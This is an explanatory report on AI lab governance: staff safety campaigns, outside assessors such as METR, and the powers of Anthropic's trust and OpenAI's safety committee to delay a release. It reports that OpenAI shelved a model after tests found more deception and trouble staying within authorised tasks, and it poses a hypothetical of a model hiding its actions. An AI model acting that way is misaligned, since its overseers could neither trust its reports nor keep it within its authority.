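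In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR kept its place, though the researchers' worst fear had been that it would not.

Altman had publicly made OpenAI's promise more than two weeks before the dismissals became news, so the timing doesn't show that the letter won it. Brockman then joined other technology executives in signing a safety agreement with President Trump that, 鉅亨網 reported, committed them to independent audits. OpenAI had also said it would follow the example of Anthropic, which announced on 15 October that six METR staff had access like an employee's.

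The letter and the publicity may still have made it embarrassing to leave METR out. Drafts of the agreements from September would help settle this. If they already included METR with the same access, the letter changed little. The agreements also do not address the researchers' other two requests, about readable reasoning and rules for staff.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and he gave up his shares. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next day, according to the Associated Press'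 *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic agreed with Coxon publicly, under their own names. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Nobody has reported that Anthropic punished them. The company had long warned of such dangers itself, which made it awkward to discipline employees for repeating the warning. Coxon had given up his shares, which made it harder to dismiss his posts as marketing, a common suspicion about warnings from AI companies.

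Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with a Republican that would require a human-operated "kill switch". Other members wanted a special session or a new committee on AI.

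But the House's Republican leaders, who controlled its agenda, showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and they planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. One senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong told Solender anonymously that extreme predictions usually hurt the credibility of those who make them. By early December members had proposed several serious bills on advanced AI, but Congress had passed none. The hacking incidents and the elections had also made the subject a higher priority, so it is unclear how much Coxon contributed to those bills.

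There is little sign that he changed anything at Anthropic. The company had recently said that it would put safety above speed when the two conflicted, but the Associated Press was already reporting this two days after his posts, so Anthropic may well have decided it before he posted. Its arrangement with METR became public in October, but by 12 September Altman was already describing wider access for evaluators as something Anthropic was doing first. Dario Amodei stayed in charge, and although the warning had reached 100 million people, investors bought the company's shares in a record offering in November.

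Coxon wanted the race to stop, which one company can't bring about alone, so he had no specific demand that Anthropic could accept or refuse. His main audience was probably the public and Congress, and he got attention from them that years of quieter resignations had not. But he gave up any chance of arguing the point from inside the company.

### What the campaigns asked for and what they got

| Campaign | Main demand | People | Cost to the lab of agreeing | Reported retaliation | Result |
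|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, 2024 | Let former staff criticise the company | A few former employees | Low | Threat to their shares | OpenAI dropped the promise of silence |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Protect staff who publish warnings | 13 | High: less control over secrets | None known for signing | OpenAI refused the main demand |
| Leading the Future, 2026 | Distance from the super PAC | Number not public | Low | None known | A public statement; Brockman paused his gifts |
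| Letter on pace, July 2026 | Slow down development | Over 1,000, including 394 at OpenAI | Very high | None known for signing | Some executives backed the idea; development went on |
| Dismissed researchers, 2026 | Keep promises on outside checks | 3 | Moderate | They had already lost their jobs | Agreements with assessors, cause unclear |
| Coxon, 2026 | Stop the race | 1, with support from colleagues | Very high | None known; he gave up his shares | Attention in Congress |

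The size of the concession demanded fits these results better than the number of supporters does. The letter on pace had by far the most signers, but it asked each lab to risk its position without being sure that the others would slow down too. The campaign over exit agreements involved few people and won within days. But there are only six cases, and demands for small concessions may succeed partly because more colleagues quietly agree with them. A large staff campaign that won a major concession would be good evidence against the importance of concession size.

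There is little sign in this record that labs feared losing researchers. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported a series of departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams that summer, which gave the company a reason to keep the remaining staff happy. Weeks later it dismissed three of them. In October, at least, its leaders seem to have worried more about leaks than about people leaving. No campaign after 2023 included a public threat by hundreds of employees to resign together, and no rival offered to hire them all. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed in July were a small minority of what was by then a staff of several thousand, whereas 97% had signed the letter for Altman.

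The type of complaint may explain who got punished. Brockman's gifts were in public records, so employees could object to them without revealing a secret. Safety researchers usually need internal details to make their case or get an outsider's opinion, so a company can fire them for how they handled information without addressing their concern. Some of those firings would be fair, but in other cases the handling of information would just be an excuse.

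Since January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has barred large AI developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can deal with it. The list does not include nonprofits such as Redwood. Researchers who want to warn somebody outside their lab are therefore safer writing to an official, even though experts at such nonprofits would understand them better.

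The House Democrats also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They were in the minority when they wrote and could not compel an answer. Their party takes control of the House in January 2027 and will then be able to issue subpoenas through House committees.

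## Safety powers written into company charters

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed could only ask its leaders to keep their promises on safety. Two other groups can, on paper, force a company's leaders to do so. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the company's directors. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appoints all of OpenAI's directors and has a committee that can stop the release of a model. A safety-motivated faction with a majority in either group could in principle act without leaks or petitions. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable body.

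Nobody knows how either group would fare in an open fight with a chief executive, because there has not been one since 2023. The main evidence is therefore filings, charters and official agreements, which reliably show who may make a decision but are much less reliable on whether the decision would stand.

### Who Anthropic's trustees are and what they control

Anthropic created its trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who advised the company, explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect a growing number of directors. They now elect four of the seven. According to Anthropic's S-1 filing, the trust can also remove the directors it elects. The founders' special share carries no vote on these four directors.

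Lichtenberg listed four Anthropic trustees and an empty fifth seat in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Shah is the only one of the five original trustees remaining. Another, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, left in 2024 and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the current trustees has made a career in AI safety.

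Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company. Since only trustees vote, investors and staff cannot pack the trust in an election, but a faction with no ally among the trustees can gain one only by persuading them. The trustees also advise the board and management.

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to do anything. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the S-1 denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to work through the directors they choose. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as able to block major decisions. On loops's reading, the charter in force that month gave the trust a weaker right to advance notice of certain steps, presumably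 so that its directors could try to stop them.

Management also has some influence over who joins the board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". KSL reported that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust is better represented on the board's safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of two directors the trust had elected, Novartis's chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

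The trustees have used their power to appoint directors but so far are not known to have removed one. Directors elected by the trust became a majority of the board when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026. Jay Kreps, another of the four trust-elected directors, resigned the next month, and loops attributed his resignation to a probable conflict of interest. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, so they had gone more than four months without the majority that is the main point of the arrangement. They may have been searching carefully, but they would probably have hurried if they had expected a fight.

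### How shareholders could overrule the trust

The trust's designers included what they called a failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said in 2023 that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but did not publish the figures. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, argues that this might leave the trustees with little real power. It also points to a clause that lets the company, and groups of large, long-standing shareholders, enforce the trust's terms. Trustees who went too far could therefore face a lawsuit from the company they are supposed to supervise.

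Anthropic made the trust agreement public on 26 October 2026, as one of 33 exhibits to its S-1. Earlier that month, loops had complained that the agreement was secret. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the exhibits.

Who must be in the majority matters more than how large it must be. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees apparently get this power from Class E shares, a new class for all staff except the co-founders. These shares carry votes on a few specified matters and no claim on profits. Amazon and Google, whose shares normally carry no votes, have almost no say in overruling the trust.

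Outside investors had more say before the listing, when holders of preferred shares elected their own director. In September The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. The founders now dominate the vote for that seat too, while the trust has kept its four seats. The change therefore took more power from investors than from the trustees, but it also strengthened the one group that could lead an attempt to overrule the trustees.

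### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's board does not depend on how much of the company it owns. In 2025 it received a stake and a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If OpenAI issues new shares to investors, the Foundation will own a smaller percentage but keep the same power to appoint directors. Campaigners believe other shareholders can also remove directors, but even then the Foundation would choose the replacements.

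The overlap between the two boards is a bigger problem. Of the Foundation's 11 directors, only Christiano and the safety committee's chair do not also sit on the company's board. Replacing the company's directors would take six votes, so at least four would have to come from members of the company's own board.

When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman led it and it could only make recommendations to the full board (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Since the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, it has been a committee of the Foundation's board and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend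 the company's board meetings and see the safety information that directors get. In late 2025, the committee's other three members sat on both boards.

On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, while Anthropic's must also weigh shareholders' interests. This gives OpenAI's directors a clearer legal basis if they choose to accept a loss for the sake of safety.

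### A disputed release

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The documents give part of the answer. Suppose Anthropic or OpenAI has finished a model that it expects to earn billions of dollars, but tests suggest that the model sometimes hides what it has done. Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee want to wait six months, but the chief executive, most of the staff and the main investors want to release the model now.

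| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order the delay | The company's board | The safety committee |
| Votes needed | Four of seven directors | Three of four members, as of late 2025 |
| Main sources of information | Management and METR's staff | Management and outside assessors |
| Who can reverse it | Founders and employees together, by changing the trust | The Foundation's full board, by changing the committee |
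| What staff can do | Vote or threaten to leave | Threaten to leave |

To postpone a product at Anthropic, the trustees would first have to persuade the four directors they elected, who could outvote the other three if they all agreed. If one of those four seats was empty, as in October, the vote would be tied three to three. Dario Amodei could probably have broken the tie under the pre-listing charter, because postponing a product is unlikely to be a conflict of interest for him.

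If one of the four directors sided with management, the trustees could remove and replace that director. They would have to agree to do so, and four trustees can split evenly. They would also need a candidate willing to join the board during a fight. The new director could not properly promise to vote for the delay, because directors owe the company their own judgment.

OpenAI's committee could order the halt without a vote of the company's board. With four members, it would need three votes, at least two of them from people who also sit on that board.

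Both groups would learn about the problem mainly from people who want to release the model. As in Aghion and Tirole's economic model, these people would have little reason to volunteer what they know. Outside assessors such as METR, which now has access to both companies, reduce this difficulty. A written report from an assessor would be much better evidence than the largely second-hand memo that OpenAI's directors relied on in 2023.

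At OpenAI, opponents of the delay could act quickly. A board can normally change who sits on its committees, so six of the Foundation's 11 directors could probably replace the committee members who voted for the delay. The Foundation might not have to give California's attorney general advance notice of the replacements, but he could still object that they had made the agreement meaningless.

Anthropic's founders and employees would need more time, because a listed company generally has to tell its shareholders about such a change before it takes effect. That could take weeks, and the dispute would become public in the meantime. Even if the trustees lost, they would get part of the delay they wanted.

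A staff threat to leave would probably be less effective than in 2023. Most staff would presumably rather wait six months for one product, under a leader who still had his job, than move to a rival. The guardians could also show them the test results, whereas OpenAI's directors gave hardly any reasons for dismissing Altman. But OpenAI employees hoping to sell shares after its listing would worry about anything that might lower the price.

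OpenAI's staff had to put the company's survival at risk by threatening to leave before they could overrule its board, but Anthropic's employees could overrule the trustees by voting with the founders to weaken the trust. Rijo found that employees lose their voting stock if they go to work for a competitor, so those who wanted to overrule the trustees would have to vote before they left. This probably makes a walkout less likely and a defeat for the trustees more likely.

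If the chief executive refused to hold the model back, the guardians' last resort would be to dismiss him. The four directors elected by Anthropic's trust could do this by majority vote. OpenAI's committee would need the company's board to act, or six of the Foundation's directors to replace that board. Either way, a disagreement about a product would become a contest for control, and the guardians would face many of the pressures that defeated OpenAI's directors. Both sides have reasons to avoid this, so they seem most likely to settle on a shorter delay with extra safeguards.

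### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercial model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). Its reasons were much like those in the example. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

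Executives appear to have made this decision. Jain, an executive, cited the company's standards to explain it, and there seems to be no public record of an order from the Safety and Security Committee. Having executives decide also fits OpenAI's usual procedure. Under the framework the company published in April 2025, a staff group advises on whether a model's safeguards are adequate, executives decide, and the committee can review their decision.

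If the committee had overruled executives who wanted to launch the model, this would be the best evidence so far that a safety body can stop a commercial product. A decision by executives is also encouraging, because it means they will sometimes accept a delay without being forced to, but they can decide differently next time without asking anyone. Members of Congress were also demanding records of the summer's hacking incidents that month, which gave executives another reason to be careful. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

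The committee may still have influenced the decision. Executives who expect a veto have good reason to withdraw a model first, so a powerful committee, like an idle one, could go years without issuing a veto. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. It would help to know when the committee first saw Astra's test results and whether the executives had already decided by then.

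### What the unused powers are worth

Money is the most obvious reason to expect Anthropic's trustees to give way. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, which Anthropic redacted from the published contract. Holding back a profitable model for six months could make the company miss them. Investors also have high expectations, since Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and the trustees would see the market's reaction to a delay within hours. Management has also told investors that it won't slow development on its own. Mowshowitz read the S-1 as committing Anthropic to slow down only if the whole industry does, and as predicting that it will lose to its rivals unless AI can speed up its own improvement.

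But Mowshowitz also put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the share offering. That is nearly twice what it has committed to pay within a year, so Anthropic could probably survive a six-month delay to one model. Management would have a strong financial argument against the trustees, but no reason to think the trustees would destroy the company.

Legal duties do more to protect directors who want a delay than to help anyone force one. Delaware law gives the directors of a public benefit corporation wide freedom to balance profit against public purpose, if they are informed and have no personal interest in the decision. An investor who sued over a delay would therefore probably lose, and so would a shareholder who sued because the directors had refused to delay. Anyone with $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares can bring the second kind of case. OpenAI's duty to put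 the mission first on safety is stricter, and a state attorney general can try to enforce it.

Defenders of these bodies can reply that the power to appoint directors works best long before a dispute. Trustees can choose directors who will ask to see test results, and executives may never propose a risky release if they expect the board to object. Trustees can also give advice in private. Such influence leaves little public evidence, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the trustees have any.

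The trust's appointments are the best available clue to whether its appointees would support a delay. It has chosen the founders of the software company Confluent and of Netflix, a former White House official who had also been a senior business executive, and Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Novartis works under strict safety regulation, and Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines. All of them have experience of running large organisations, but none was known mainly for work on AI safety. They might support a delay if the evidence was good, but nothing in their careers suggests that the trustees picked them to insist on one.

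The trust's power should grow once so many founders have left that their special share lapses. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The current trustees will help decide who holds that power, because they elect their own successors.
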